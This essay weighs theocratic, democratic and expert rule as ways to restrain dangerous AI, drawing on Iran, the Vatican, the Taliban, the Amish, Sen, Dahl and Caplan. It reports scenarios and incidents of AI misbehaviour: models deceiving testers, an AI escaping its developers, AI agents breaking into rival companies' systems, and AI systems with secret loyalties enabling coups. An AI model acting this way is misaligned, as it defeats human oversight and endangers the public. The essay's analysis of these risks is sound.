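In 1970, nine years before he came to power in Iran, Ruhollah Khomeini developed the most influential modern theory of clerical rule in lectures to seminary students in Najaf, Iraq. The lectures became the book *Islamic Government*.

Islamic law covers taxes, punishments and defence as well as worship. Khomeini argued that such a law needs a government to carry it out, which is why the Prophet Muhammad governed as well as preached. Twelver Shia Muslims, the majority in Iran, believe that authority then passed to a line of twelve Imams, the last of whom has been hidden from the world since the ninth century. Khomeini thought it absurd that God would have intended the law to lapse during the Imam's absence, so he reasoned that somebody had to govern in the meantime, and that this person had to be just and know the law. Since jurists know the law best,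 he concluded that a just jurist has the same authority to govern as the Prophet had, though not the same spiritual rank.

He considered this the opposite of despotism. God alone makes law, the jurist applies it, and a jurist who acts unjustly forfeits his position.

The weakest step in the argument is from the jurists' knowledge of religious law to their right to rule. A government could enforce religious law and consult jurists about it without giving them power. Abu al-Qasim al-Khoei, one of the most senior Shia scholars of the time, limited the jurist's guardianship to much narrower matters, such as the care of orphans who had no other guardian. Training in jurisprudence also does not help anyone judge whether an AI model is deceiving its developers, so a ruling jurist would depend on engineers for the facts, as an elected minister does.

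Iran's constitution was supposed to guard against an unjust jurist. An elected body of clerics, the Assembly of Experts, chooses the supreme leader and can dismiss him. But it has never dismissed a leader, and the Guardian Council vets candidates for the Assembly, as it does for president and parliament. The leader appoints the Council's six clerics and the head of the judiciary, who nominates the Council's other six members.

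Khomeini himself did the most to weaken the idea that religious law binds the ruler. In the 1980s the Guardian Council repeatedly blocked economic legislation as contrary to Islam. In January 1988 the president, Ali Khamenei, said in a sermon that the government could act only within the limits of divine ordinances. Khomeini corrected him in an open letter, writing that government was itself one of the primary ordinances of Islam and took priority over others, even prayer, fasting and pilgrimage. He added that the state could cancel an agreement it had made under religious law if the agreement harmed the interests of the country and Islam. A month later he set up the Expediency Council to settle disputes between parliament and the Guardian Council.

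On this view, the supreme leader may set aside almost any prohibition to preserve the state, so even an absolute ban depends on weighing harms against benefits. Every legal system makes some allowance for emergencies, and a leader could also use this power to close a data centre over its owner's objections. But a government tempted to build superintelligence would probably say it had to do so to survive, because a rival was close to building it first.

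### The ruling against nuclear weapons

The best real example of a theocratic ban on a dangerous technology is a fatwa that Khamenei issued after he succeeded Khomeini in 1989. A fatwa is a jurist's opinion on a point of religious law, and this one declared the production, stockpiling and use of nuclear weapons forbidden under Islam. Iranian diplomats cited it to the International Atomic Energy Agency in 2005. As recently as July 2026, the state broadcaster PressTV praised it as proof that faith-based reasoning could guide nations towards peace, in *Imam Khamenei's historic fatwa against nuclear weapons through lens of civilization-building jurisprudence* (2026).

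Iran did not build a nuclear bomb while Khamenei lived, even though it had hostile nuclear-armed neighbours and the technical ability to come close. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that it had halted an organised weapons programme in late 2003, around the time Khamenei began to speak publicly against such weapons. But the halt also followed the American invasion of Iraq and the exposure of Iran's secret enrichment sites, either of which could explain it. From 2021 Iran enriched uranium to 60 per cent, far beyond the needs of its power reactor and close to weapons grade. This record is consistent with a sincere religious limit, but also with a decision to stay just short of a bomb to avoid an attack.

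The attack came anyway, and Khamenei's ruling against nuclear weapons barely outlasted him. Its legal standing was uncertain after the strike that killed him in February 2026, because most Twelver jurists hold that a believer should follow a living authority and needs a living jurist's permission to go on following a dead one. In November a senior general said that Islamic rulings on nuclear weapons could change, according to Goldberg (2026), in *Could Iran legalize nuclear bombs?* Some political and religious leaders had gone further and supported nuclear weapons, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's political, religious leaders shift positions to support nuclear weapons*. The foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, then told the American commentator Tucker Carlson in an interview broadcast on 7 December that the fatwa no longer existed, as Hindustan Times reported in *‘No fatwa anymore’*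 (2026). He offered a diplomatic restraint instead, maintaining that an agreement with Washington could still ensure that Iran never built a weapon, according to the Gujarati outlet Akila News (2026).

A defender of religious restraint can fairly argue that few rules would survive a foreign attack that killed the head of state, and that states also abandon treaties in wartime. A ban endorsed by many senior jurists would also have been more durable than one man's opinion. But an ordinary statute does not lapse when the legislators who passed it die. Khamenei's caution about nuclear weapons also did not extend to AI. In 2021 he called for Iran to become one of the world's top ten countries in the field.

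### Vatican City's decree on AI

Vatican City is the only theocracy with a religiously inspired law specifically about AI. The pope holds full legislative, executive and judicial power there, and most laws are made by the Pontifical Commission for Vatican City State, whose cardinals and other members he appoints. The commission's *Linee Guida in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2024) was decreed on 16 December and took effect on 1 January 2025. Its preamble cites *Laudato Si'*, Pope Francis's 2015 encyclical on the environment, in which he warned that technology gives those who control it dominance over everyone else.

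The Governorate of Vatican City State, which administers the territory, summed up the principle as refusing to let technology overtake or replace human beings. It called the guidelines a "compass" for future laws.

The Catholic Virginian's *Vatican City State puts AI guidelines in place* lists the bans. They cover AI that discriminates, creates social inequalities, excludes people with disabilities, harms people through subliminal manipulation, violates human rights, encourages crime or endangers the state's security, as well as any use that conflicts with the pope's mission or the integrity of the Catholic Church. Most of these bans would look familiar in a secular statute. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, also restricts subliminal manipulation. The distinctively religious clause, on the pope's mission, protects the ruler. If a future pope decided that his mission required some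 risky use of AI, nobody could cite the clause against him.

A five-member Commission on Artificial Intelligence drafts further rules and monitors how Vatican bodies use the technology. Sister Raffaella Petrini, president of the Governorate of Vatican City State, chose its members from the state's legal, telecommunications and security offices, according to the Governorate's *Appointment of members of the Commission on Artificial Intelligence*. They serve three-year terms, report every six months on the effects of AI, and warn the Governorate of risks. The new rules confine AI to areas such as legal research and organising legal work, and Governorate officials insist that it must never replace a human decision. The standard is strict, but the commission supervises the same administration that appoints its members.

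The decree also reaches very few people. Vatican City has fewer than a thousand residents, and according to Interaksyon's *A look at Vatican City’s new artificial intelligence law*, the rules do not apply to the whole Roman Curia, the central administration of the Catholic Church. No company trains a frontier model in Vatican City. The Vatican has therefore never had to give up a large profit or a military advantage to keep its rules, and its example does not show whether a religious state with a leading AI company would do so.

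### The Taliban's internet shutdown

Afghanistan has been a harsher test of religious authority over technology. The supreme leader of the Taliban, the Islamist movement that retook the country in 2021, is Hibatullah Akhundzada, who rules by religious decree from Kandahar. In September 2025 officials cut off fibre-optic internet in several provinces, and a provincial spokesman said Akhundzada had ordered it to prevent immorality. On 29 September almost all internet and mobile phone service in the country went down. Flights stopped, banks could not make transfers, aid agencies lost contact with their staff, and women lost the online lessons that had replaced the schools and universities the Taliban had closed to them.

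Service returned after about two days. The government denied imposing a ban and blamed worn-out cables, but this explanation fitted poorly with what the provincial spokesman had said.

No democracy could easily have turned off a national network that fast, so the episode supports the claim that religious rulers can act without regard for commerce. But they could not sustain the shutdown, even in one of the world's least connected countries. A state that relied on AI to run its hospitals, banks and army would find a shutdown much harder to endure. Officials gave vice as their reason, and a ruler who judges technology by that standard may ban films and chatbots while leaving a dangerous laboratory alone.

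The Taliban's ban on opium is better evidence for the defenders. Akhundzada prohibited poppy growing in April 2022, and the UN drugs office estimated that cultivation fell by 95 per cent by the following year. It remained low in 2024 and 2025, despite the crop's value to some of the world's poorest farmers. But poppies grow in open fields, where satellites and local officials can find them. The Taliban preached to farmers but also arrested them and destroyed their crops, so the ban's success may be due as much to force as to religious belief.

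### The Amish

The Amish show that religious restraint can last without a state to enforce it. They are a Christian community of about 400,000 people of Swiss and German Anabaptist descent, nearly all in the United States and Canada. Each congregation of a few dozen families lives by an Ordnung, a mostly unwritten set of rules on dress, conduct and technology. Members discuss the rules twice a year and must agree on them before they take communion.

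The sociologist Donald Kraybill, who studied the Amish for decades, found that they judge a technology by what it would do to family and community. They do not consider machines evil in themselves. Most groups forbid members to own cars, because ownership would scatter the congregation, but let them ride in other people's. Many keep telephones out of the house but allow a shared one in a shed nearby. Sometimes a congregation lets a few members try a device and watches what happens before deciding whether to allow it.

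The Amish are the most successful example of religious restraint on technology, but their system bears little resemblance to theocracy. They accept the rules as adults, when they choose baptism. Those who break their vows may face shunning, which is painful and can divide families, but they can leave. Most children raised in the community stay. Amish success is also evidence that a ban can last without being absolute, since congregations constantly revise theirs.

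The Amish restrain only themselves, however. They have kept television out of their homes for generations, but this hasn't stopped other Americans from owning one. Similarly, a superintelligence built by outsiders could kill the Amish along with everyone else. The Amish also rely on the state, which defends them and has made legal exceptions for their way of life. In 1972, for example, the US Supreme Court exempted their children from compulsory high school.

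### The pope as a voice in politics

Religious leaders can also try to influence technology by persuading citizens and governments, who remain free to ignore them. Pope Leo XIV, elected in May 2025, has made AI a central concern. He told the cardinals that he chose his name partly in memory of Leo XIII, who responded to the first industrial revolution, and that AI now posed new challenges to human dignity, justice and labour.

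Pope Leo XIV developed the theme in *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical, or formal teaching letter, on protecting the human person in the time of AI. He signed it on 15 May 2026, exactly 135 years after Leo XIII issued *Rerum Novarum* (Holy See Press Office, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026). In that letter, Leo XIII asked governments to protect factory workers and defended their right to form associations. He claimed moral authority over the treatment of labour but left legislation to the state.

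Later popes and Vatican offices built a body of social teaching on this division of roles, and it bears directly on who should regulate AI. In 1931 Pius XI set out the principle of subsidiarity, that a higher authority should not take over what smaller bodies can do for themselves. *Antiqua et Nova*, a Vatican note on AI from January 2025, applied this principle by giving families, companies, governments and international organisations each a share of the responsibility, and also warned about the concentration of AI in a few powerful companies. Francis had already asked the world's governments for a binding treaty on AI in his message for the 2024 World Day of Peace.

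Subsidiarity allows a strong central authority for problems that smaller bodies cannot handle, and a parish or town council cannot stop an international race to superintelligence. John XXIII argued in *Pacem in Terris* (1963) that some problems require a public authority with worldwide reach, which nations must create by consent and which must protect human rights. Those conditions would not reassure Peter Thiel, who associates world government with the Antichrist.

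Catholic teaching is fairly clearly opposed to theocracy. The Second Vatican Council declared in 1965 that nobody may force people to act against their conscience in religious matters. John Paul II wrote in 1991 that the Church valued democracy because it lets citizens choose their rulers, hold them to account and replace them peacefully. A Catholic who wanted clergy to govern Europe or America to stop AI would have to argue against both statements. Vatican City is an exception, which the Church justifies by the pope's need for independence from other governments.

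Religious groups can achieve a good deal without holding political power. Quakers made up most of the committee that began the British campaign against the slave trade in 1787, and Parliament abolished the trade twenty years later. The record on AI is less encouraging so far. Microsoft signed the Vatican's Rome Call for AI Ethics in 2020, but the pledge was easy to sign because it let the company carry on with its plans, and Microsoft went on to invest billions of dollars in OpenAI.

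### Objections and replies

The obvious objection to religious rule is that people of other faiths, or of none, have no reason to accept it. A Hindu engineer in Bangalore, for example, has no reason to obey a Shia jurist. This challenges the rule's legitimacy. It also affects whether the rule would work, because a halt to superintelligence has to hold everywhere and no religion has the allegiance of even a third of humanity.

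A defender could answer that different faiths can support the same ban for different reasons. Christians might say that humans bear the image of God, Muslims that God appointed them stewards of the earth, and atheists that dangerous AI could kill people. This is a good reply, and leaders of several religions joined the Rome Call despite their different beliefs. But a ban that people can support for such different reasons does not require rule by clergy, and democracies can adopt it through ordinary legislation.

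Critics also object that a few interpreters decide what God requires. Scripture does not mention neural networks, so someone has to decide whether a particular model counts as a forbidden mind. Defenders can reply that unelected judges interpret constitutions in a similar way, and that years of training and criticism from fellow scholars constrain a jurist's reading. The comparison works best where scholars are free to disagree. Hussein-Ali Montazeri, who had helped write clerical rule into Iran's constitution and was Khomeini's chosen successor, lost that position in 1989 after protesting against mass executions of prisoners. He later spent five years under house arrest for questioning Khamenei's authority. The political theorist Robert Dahl made a more general version of this objection to every form of guardianship, or rule by a minority said to have superior knowledge or virtue.

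A government finds it harder to admit an error that it has presented as the will of God. The Catholic Church condemned Galileo in 1633 for holding that the Earth moves, and a pope formally acknowledged the mistake only in 1992. Defenders of religious authority can point to doctrines that have changed faster, such as the Church's teaching on the death penalty, which Pope Francis revised in 2018 to declare the practice inadmissible. But this answer weakens their case, because the more easily interpreters can revise a prohibition, the less it differs from the secular rules it was supposed to improve on.

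They have a better reply when the risk is extinction, where Jonas's rule about bad forecasts applies. People can later lift a mistaken ban on superintelligence, but if they mistakenly permit it, there may be nobody left to correct the error. A rule that is slow to change may therefore be worth having even if it is sometimes wrong. However, this argument supports a hard-to-repeal ban on one technology, which a constitution could provide through the qualified majorities Jonas described. It doesn't justify letting the same clerics decide what women may study or who may stand for parliament.

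## The case that democracies make fewer fatal mistakes

The instrumental defence of democracy, which is based on the results governments produce, is that free societies notice their mistakes earlier and can remove leaders who refuse to correct them. Its defenders can concede that voters are often ignorant and politicians often vain. People who want planners or jurists in charge usually argue instead about who would make the best decisions.

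### How bad news reaches the top

Suppose an engineer at an AI company discovers that a new model has been deceiving its testers, and a manager who has promised a launch date does nothing. In a democracy, the engineer can go to a journalist, a regulator or a legislator. Opposition politicians gain by publicising the story, a court can order the company to hand over its records, and a president who ignores the problem may lose the next election. Any of these routes can fail, for example if the company sues the engineer or editors find the story too technical, but anyone who wants to hide the problem has to block all of them.

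In a dictatorship, the report goes up a single chain of command, and everyone in the chain has a reason to soften it. The manager answers to a minister who has told the leader that the project is going well and whose career depends on the leader's favour. When each person makes the report sound slightly better, the leader can end up badly misinformed, even if nobody set out to deceive anyone.

*Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, by the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, explains how a dictator's decisions can get worse over time. Repression protects a dictator for now but makes losing power later more dangerous, since a ruler who has jailed or killed opponents cannot expect to retire safely. The dictator therefore promotes loyal people over competent ones, which makes bad decisions more likely. This is a theoretical model, and elected leaders also like to surround themselves with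 loyalists, but they usually cannot choose the newspaper editors and opposition politicians who criticise them.

### Sen on famine

The best-known evidence for this mechanism comes from the economist Amartya Sen, who argued from the early 1980s that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. One reason he gave is that rulers do not starve, so without elections and public criticism they face no consequences when other people do. The other is that reporters reveal hunger in remote districts, which officials would rather not disclose. A government that knows about the hunger and wants to stop it can usually prevent famine cheaply, because famines rarely affect more than a tenth of the population, and paid public work lets those people buy food.

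Sen mainly compared India with China. The Bengal famine of 1943, under British rule, killed two to three million people, and India has had no famine on that scale since independence. In China, the Great Leap Forward led to a famine between 1958 and 1961 that killed close to 30 million people by Sen's figures. Local officials had competed to report record harvests, and at the height of the famine the government believed it had 100 million tonnes more grain than it did. Mao told party officials in 1962 that without democracy the leadership could not know what was happening below.

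The claim has exceptions, depending on how one defines famine and democracy. Malawi had an elected government in 2002, when hunger killed at least several hundred people. Sen also pointed out a larger limitation in *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), where he and Jean Drèze calculated that India's ordinary death rate was enough above China's to cause more deaths every eight years than China's famine had. Ordinary deaths, such as a village child's from diarrhoea, don't make the front page as mass starvation does.

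Democratic pressure therefore seems to work well against disasters that are visible and cheap to prevent, but poorly against slow, familiar ones. An AI-assisted attack on a power grid would be the first kind. The gradual replacement of people by machines that Kulveit and colleagues describe is closer to the second, and preventing it would be expensive.

### Blind spots

Some writers expect AI to solve the dictator's information problem. The historian Yuval Noah Harari argued in 2018 that machine learning could turn the concentration of information in one place, a handicap for twentieth-century dictatorships, into an advantage. Rulers could use surveillance data to learn what their subjects wanted, without tolerating elections or a free press.

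*Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) argues that AI is more likely to make the problem worse. It treats democracies and autocracies as feedback systems, in which a government acts, learns the results and adjusts. If a hiring algorithm in a democracy discriminates against a racial group, members of that group can notice, protest and seek redress. In an autocracy the same bias may go unnoticed, especially by the people at the top. Officials there also falsify figures that affect their careers. An algorithm trained on those figures will reproduce the falsehoods, and the ruler will then act on information that looks precise but is wrong.

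The political scientist Eddie Yang tested how censorship affects AI censors, as Farrell (2023) recounts in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*. Yang took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, and scored them with a model that a Chinese social media company had built to detect politically sensitive content. After decades of censorship, people do not post what they think, so AI censors are poorly trained to detect what people might say in a crisis. Training on more censored posts barely helped, but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, an uncensored network abroad, improved accuracy significantly.

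Yang's result is about censorship, and newer models have learned from large amounts of uncensored text, which may have narrowed the gap. The Chinese Communist Party has also held power since 1949 with imperfect knowledge of public opinion. For dangerous AI, the most important blind spot is inside laboratories and ministries, where officials might hide a failed safety test. A leader could ask an AI system to check on the officials, but would then be relying on AI to report accurately on whether AI is safe.

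Democracies have blind spots too. *Democracy as an information system* (Farrell, 2018) explains why the same disinformation campaigns steady the government in Russia and destabilise the United States. Democracies need citizens to share some beliefs, such as that officials count votes honestly, whereas an autocrat benefits if opponents cannot tell whom to trust. *Democracy's Dilemma*, by Farrell and the security expert Bruce Schneier, questions the traditional view that the remedy for bad speech is more speech. When speech is very easy to produce, people can answer good speech with still more bad speech, and AI has made producing it even easier.

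AI can also help citizens hold politicians to account. *AI and democracy* (Page, 2026) cites an experiment with about 3,000 participants. Those who researched political questions with AI became better at telling true information from false, and they improved about as much as those who used ordinary internet searches. In Brazil, activists built a program called Rosie that flags suspicious expense claims by members of parliament. Page adds that these benefits depend on AI companies having little power to slant what their models tell people. Otherwise a few companies could mislead the citizens who are supposed to hold those companies in check.

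### Dahl's argument against guardianship

Even a perfectly informed government would have to decide what risks to take. Robert Dahl wrote *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985) in reply to the view that nuclear strategy is too complex for ordinary citizens and that experts should decide it. He called rule by such experts guardianship and considered it the most serious rival to democracy. He thought that Americans had already let a small group take over nuclear strategy without ever deciding to.

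Dahl argued that a qualified guardian would need moral understanding, technical knowledge and the virtue to act on both. Physicists and strategists have much of the technical knowledge, but a nuclear strategist also has to decide whether a country may threaten to destroy cities, and how much danger to its own people is worth accepting to deter an enemy. Training in physics or military planning does not make anyone a better judge of these questions. Even the technical advice relies heavily on judgement, since nobody has fought a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons.

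The same argument applies to AI. Suppose all the experts agreed that a new system had a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and a 30 per cent chance of halving deaths from cancer. They could still disagree about whether to run it, because they might weigh today's patients against future generations differently or accept different levels of risk. Understanding neural networks does not give an engineer the authority to make that choice for everyone else.

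Dahl wanted experts, not voters, to set missile trajectories, but he distinguished delegating authority from giving it away. A patient, for example, lets a surgeon operate but keeps the right to refuse or to find another surgeon. Dahl also admitted that most citizens knew too little about nuclear weapons to supervise the experts properly, and proposed that randomly chosen citizens study such issues at length.

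Neither voters nor guardians have special authority over the interests of future people. A follower of Jonas could raise this as an objection to democracy, but it supports constitutional limits like those Jonas described rather than guardianship.

### Who sets the acceptable level of risk

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI companies and the safety organisations around them have taken the decision about how much risk to accept away from the public. They contrast this with the view of Chauncey Starr, an engineer on the Manhattan Project who later pioneered the analysis of nuclear risk. Starr thought that in a democracy technologists should only measure the risk, and society should decide how much of it to accept. He regarded experts making that decision themselves as a sign of autocracy.

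Starr did propose an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk that people accept in everyday life. If the chance of extinction from AI is 5 per cent, the lower of the median estimates in the survey that Smith cites, and is spread evenly over fifty years, the risk is equivalent to 1,000 deaths a year per million people. That is ten times Starr's limit, and most people would probably want a stricter limit for an event that left no survivors. The 5 per cent is a guess, but companies that go ahead while their own staff give similar estimates are in effect deciding how much risk is acceptable for everyone.

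Khlaaf and Myers West would probably dislike this calculation. They are mainly concerned with military AI and think talk of existential risk is speculative and helps companies justify weaker standards in the name of beating China. They are right to warn that companies can use fear this way, but many independent researchers also take the risk seriously. If the danger is real, Khlaaf and Myers West's complaint about who decides becomes more pressing.

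They also give democracy more credit than Dahl did, attributing American nuclear safety standards to broad deliberation among elected representatives, regulators and experts. Dahl thought the public had lost control of nuclear weapons. Both views can be right, because civilian reactors, unlike warheads, needed public licences. Frontier AI has been more like warheads, except that private companies rather than the government hold most of the secrets.

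Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, made a similar complaint when he presented an open letter on the subject. "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK," he said, according to PR Daily's *Open letter on AI safeguards puts pressure on tech companies to respond*.

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp directed the same criticism at academics in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They argued that a small, unrepresentative group of scholars dominated the study of existential risk and had built their own moral views into its basic concepts. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) use a standard definition from the philosopher Toby Ord, which describes an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. Under that definition, as under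 Bostrom's view of stagnation, a permanent ban on superintelligence might itself count as a catastrophe. Someone content for humanity to live much as it does now for another million years has no reason to agree.

Cremer and Kemp wanted scholars to study extinction separately from such ideals, include a much wider range of people and views, and open decisions about extreme risk to democratic judgement. Outsiders can notice when a supposedly technical conclusion depends on a moral assumption that only a few people hold. Wider participation will not by itself improve forecasts, however, since most people cannot estimate whether a model could escape its developers' control.

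### The resignations of 2026

Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 gave open criticism a large audience. He had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). His resignation post passed 100 million views within days. Fortune (2026) compared this with earlier warnings by Jan Leike, whose post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma, whose post on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew roughly a million in two days. Staff had therefore been free to warn the public for more than two years before most people paid attention.

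Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that some critics think the companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and attract regulation that favours established firms. Coxon had a good answer, because he left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). Outsiders could weigh that sacrifice when judging his claims. A Chinese engineer who published a similar attack on a state-backed project could not count on the post staying online.

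Public attention to AI risk surged after Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and company chiefs added to it by calling for a slowdown (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* reported that the United States and China began a dialogue on AI later that month, and that six AI companies reached an accord with the White House in October. The order of events does not prove that Coxon caused any of this, especially since OpenAI's agents had broken into other companies' systems only two months earlier.

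The companies changed less than the debate did. OpenAI released a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, within days of the resignation, and Anthropic went ahead with its public share sale. In the November midterm elections, the Democrats won large majorities in Congress. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) thinks this makes strong AI legislation much more likely. But President Trump can still veto it, as *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* (Revell, 2026) notes. Three months after Coxon's warning, American companies still had no legal duty to slow down.

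### Ignorant and indifferent voters

Hashim does not think AI decided many votes outside some local races and ballot measures. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports a poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress, but more named other issues, including corruption and the cost of living. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of campaign messages on 1,063 people. Threats to jobs and children were the most persuasive themes, while existential risk was the least persuasive in every demographic group.

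Voters can still restrain AI for reasons of their own. They passed more than 30 local measures against data centres in November, and Hashim quotes a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoria might affect about 45 per cent of planned American capacity. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* points out that many opponents of data centres worry about water and electricity bills. Restrictions adopted for that reason could slow the race for a while, but they could also just move the computers to where power is cheaper.

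The philosopher Jason Brennan thinks voter ignorance undermines democracy's claim to rule. In *Against Democracy* (2016), he argued that a single vote almost never changes a result, so people have little reason to study politics and many treat it like a team sport. He thinks an election decided by ignorant voters deserves no more respect than a conviction by jurors who didn't listen to the evidence. He proposed experimenting with epistocracy, which gives better-informed citizens more political power. One version gives extra votes to people who pass a test. In another, everyone votes and takes a quiz, and statisticians estimate how the same population would have voted if it had known the answers. Brennan would keep civil liberties and checks on government, so his argument does not support dictatorship.

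A theorem by the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet shows that a large electorate magnifies its voters' slight tendency to be right or wrong. Suppose 10,001 people vote on a question with a right answer, and each independently has a 51 per cent chance of getting it right. The majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. If each person's chance falls to 49 per cent, the majority will be right only about 2 per cent of the time.

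Real voters do not judge independently, and Hélène Landemore's *Democratic Reason* (2013) emphasised their diversity instead. People with different backgrounds make different mistakes, which can cancel out, while a group of similar experts may all miss the same thing. This is a good reply to Brennan as long as voters' mistakes differ. If most voters get their information about AI from the same few chatbots, they may start to make the same mistakes.

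Epistocracy also has a practical weakness because somebody has to write the voter test. Officials in the American South used literacy tests for decades to keep Black citizens from voting. A test on AI would favour people in the industry, many of whom own shares in it. It would measure knowledge of facts, which Dahl argued gives nobody the authority to decide how to weigh moral considerations.

The instrumental defence also doesn't require voters to have much expertise. They have to notice that things have gone badly and vote the government out. However, this reply applies only to failures that voters survive.

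### Disasters that happen once

China's famine was horrific, but the country survived and could abandon the policies that caused it. If a superintelligence killed everyone, no government would be left to learn from the mistake. Regimes therefore have to be compared on how well they can spot such a mistake beforehand.

Small accidents are one source of warning. *The most urgent warning shot yet* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) describes the July 2026 escape of an OpenAI model in these terms. Outsiders who are free to investigate such incidents can find faults that a company or ministry would prefer to overlook. In the Soviet Union, by contrast, secrecy about reactor defects helped cause the Chernobyl disaster. People can also criticise a plan before anything goes wrong, as Coxon did.

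But an AI system capable of deceiving its testers might behave well until nobody could stop it, so the largest failure could come without smaller ones before it. Even if minor incidents do come first, voters who see engineers fix them quickly may conclude that engineers can fix anything. Gradual disempowerment is a different problem, because every step may be survivable and citizens could still lose their means of correcting the mistake before they recognise it.

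Criticism has to come before any decision that nobody can reverse. Democracies already require this in some fields. Drug companies must show regulators evidence of safety before they sell a new medicine, and reactor operators need a licence before they start up. A similar rule for frontier AI would require voters to accept real sacrifices to prevent a harm they had never seen. India's long neglect of everyday hunger is a discouraging precedent. An autocrat could impose the rule overnight, but it would work only if officials reported failed tests even when the leader wanted the project to succeed.

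## The danger of permanent tyranny

A government with enough power to stop dangerous AI might also have enough to make itself impossible to remove. The economist Bryan Caplan gave the classic version of this warning in "The Totalitarian Threat", his chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Bostrom and Milan Ćirković. Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. When he quoted the figure in a blog post for Econlib (2008), he added that readers who feared for their own future were taking him too seriously.

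### How totalitarian regimes used to end

A totalitarian government tries to control work, family life and belief as well as politics. The worst examples of the twentieth century did not last long. Hitler's "thousand-year Reich" ended after twelve years, when Germany lost the war. The Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party fell from power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let Chinese people resume fairly normal lives. In a 2005 Econlib post, Caplan asked whether such regimes are bound to be short-lived or whether the world was just lucky.

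He thought their weak point was succession. A dictator can spend decades removing opponents and still hand power to someone who no longer believes in the system. A regime could try to prevent this by keeping future leaders away from foreign ideas, but as long as it has freer rivals, it needs leaders who understand foreign science and weapons. People who study the outside world closely enough to compete with it also learn that its citizens live better, and some lose faith in their own system. Mikhail Gorbachev travelled in Western Europe before he came to power, and later wrote that the trips had shaken his belief in the superiority of socialism.

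Caplan therefore feared any technology that solves the succession problem, and any movement towards world government. Medicine might keep a dictator alive for centuries, genetic tests might help a regime pick obedient heirs, and constant surveillance would expose doubters early. A world government could raise its heirs in ignorance without falling behind rivals, because it would have none. Its subjects would also have nowhere to flee, according to an essay from the Cato Institute. Caplan's estimate of 5 per cent falls to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not decrease, and rises to 25 per cent if only one is left.

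These are guesses. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, published by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, takes the same mechanisms seriously but puts the risk much lower. North Korea also complicates the theory. One family has ruled it since 1948, through two successions, even though South Korea is far richer. A regime that accepts poverty can evidently survive comparison with a richer neighbour for a long time, although this one has also had Chinese support and, since 2006, nuclear weapons.

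Caplan did not consider what AI might do for a dictator. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that AI able to do nearly all human intellectual work would make lock-in possible, meaning a political order that nobody can remove or correct. Past regimes have fallen to foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, social change and rebellion, and such AI could help a ruler overcome each of these. Computers can store many exact copies of a ruler's aims. After the ruler dies, AI systems could apply those aims to new situations, while others compare those systems with earlier versions to catch any drift. If no outside power could challenge it, such an institution might last for millions of years. The paper argues that this would be feasible but does not show that anyone is likely to do it.

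### Coups without soldiers

Dictators have also fallen because their own forces refused to obey. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow and ordered an elite KGB unit to prepare an assault on the Russian parliament building. The unit's officers would not carry out the assault, and the coup collapsed within three days.

A machine might follow that order, a possibility central to the 2025 Forethought report on AI-enabled coups by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. They warn about AI systems that are openly loyal to a leader, systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the most capable systems. If a company or government agency kept its best models to itself, a few leaders could have the equivalent of millions of strategists, hackers and propagandists, while anyone who might resist had only weaker models. The plotters would not need a large army,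 since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept the rest of the armed forces from intervening. A secret loyalty could also spread, because AI systems help to build their successors and could pass it on.

Exclusive access to advanced AI is a problem for anyone who wants a strong state to make AI safe. A government might reasonably merge its country's AI projects to end a race between them and guard the results more closely, but it would then have created the exclusive access that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear. They recommend that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup whoever gives the order, that outsiders test the systems for hidden loyalties, and that no single office have sole use of the most capable ones. A democracy has courts, legislators and rival agencies that could share the checking, while a ruler who has got rid of them would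 have to set up new ones.

Nobody has yet carried out such a coup, and armies still depend on people. But AI agents already have some of the necessary skills, such as breaking into well-defended networks, and a coup has to succeed only once.

### When rulers need fewer people

Rulers might also have less reason to share power. *Tearing at the Seams* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews research on why elites once gave ordinary people the vote. One explanation is that governments needed mass armies and the taxes to pay for them, and offered political rights in exchange. This would explain why Europe passed most of its universal suffrage laws around major wars. Another is that factory owners came to depend on educated workers, who could bargain for more. If machines do the fighting and most of the work, rulers would no longer have either reason to share power.

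Democracies have also tended to outperform their rivals. Von Knebel cites an estimate that national income per person rises by about 20 per cent after a country becomes democratic. That advantage could shrink if AI does the inventing and helps autocrats process information, although the distorted data that Farrell and others describe is a reason to doubt that AI would help autocrats in this way.

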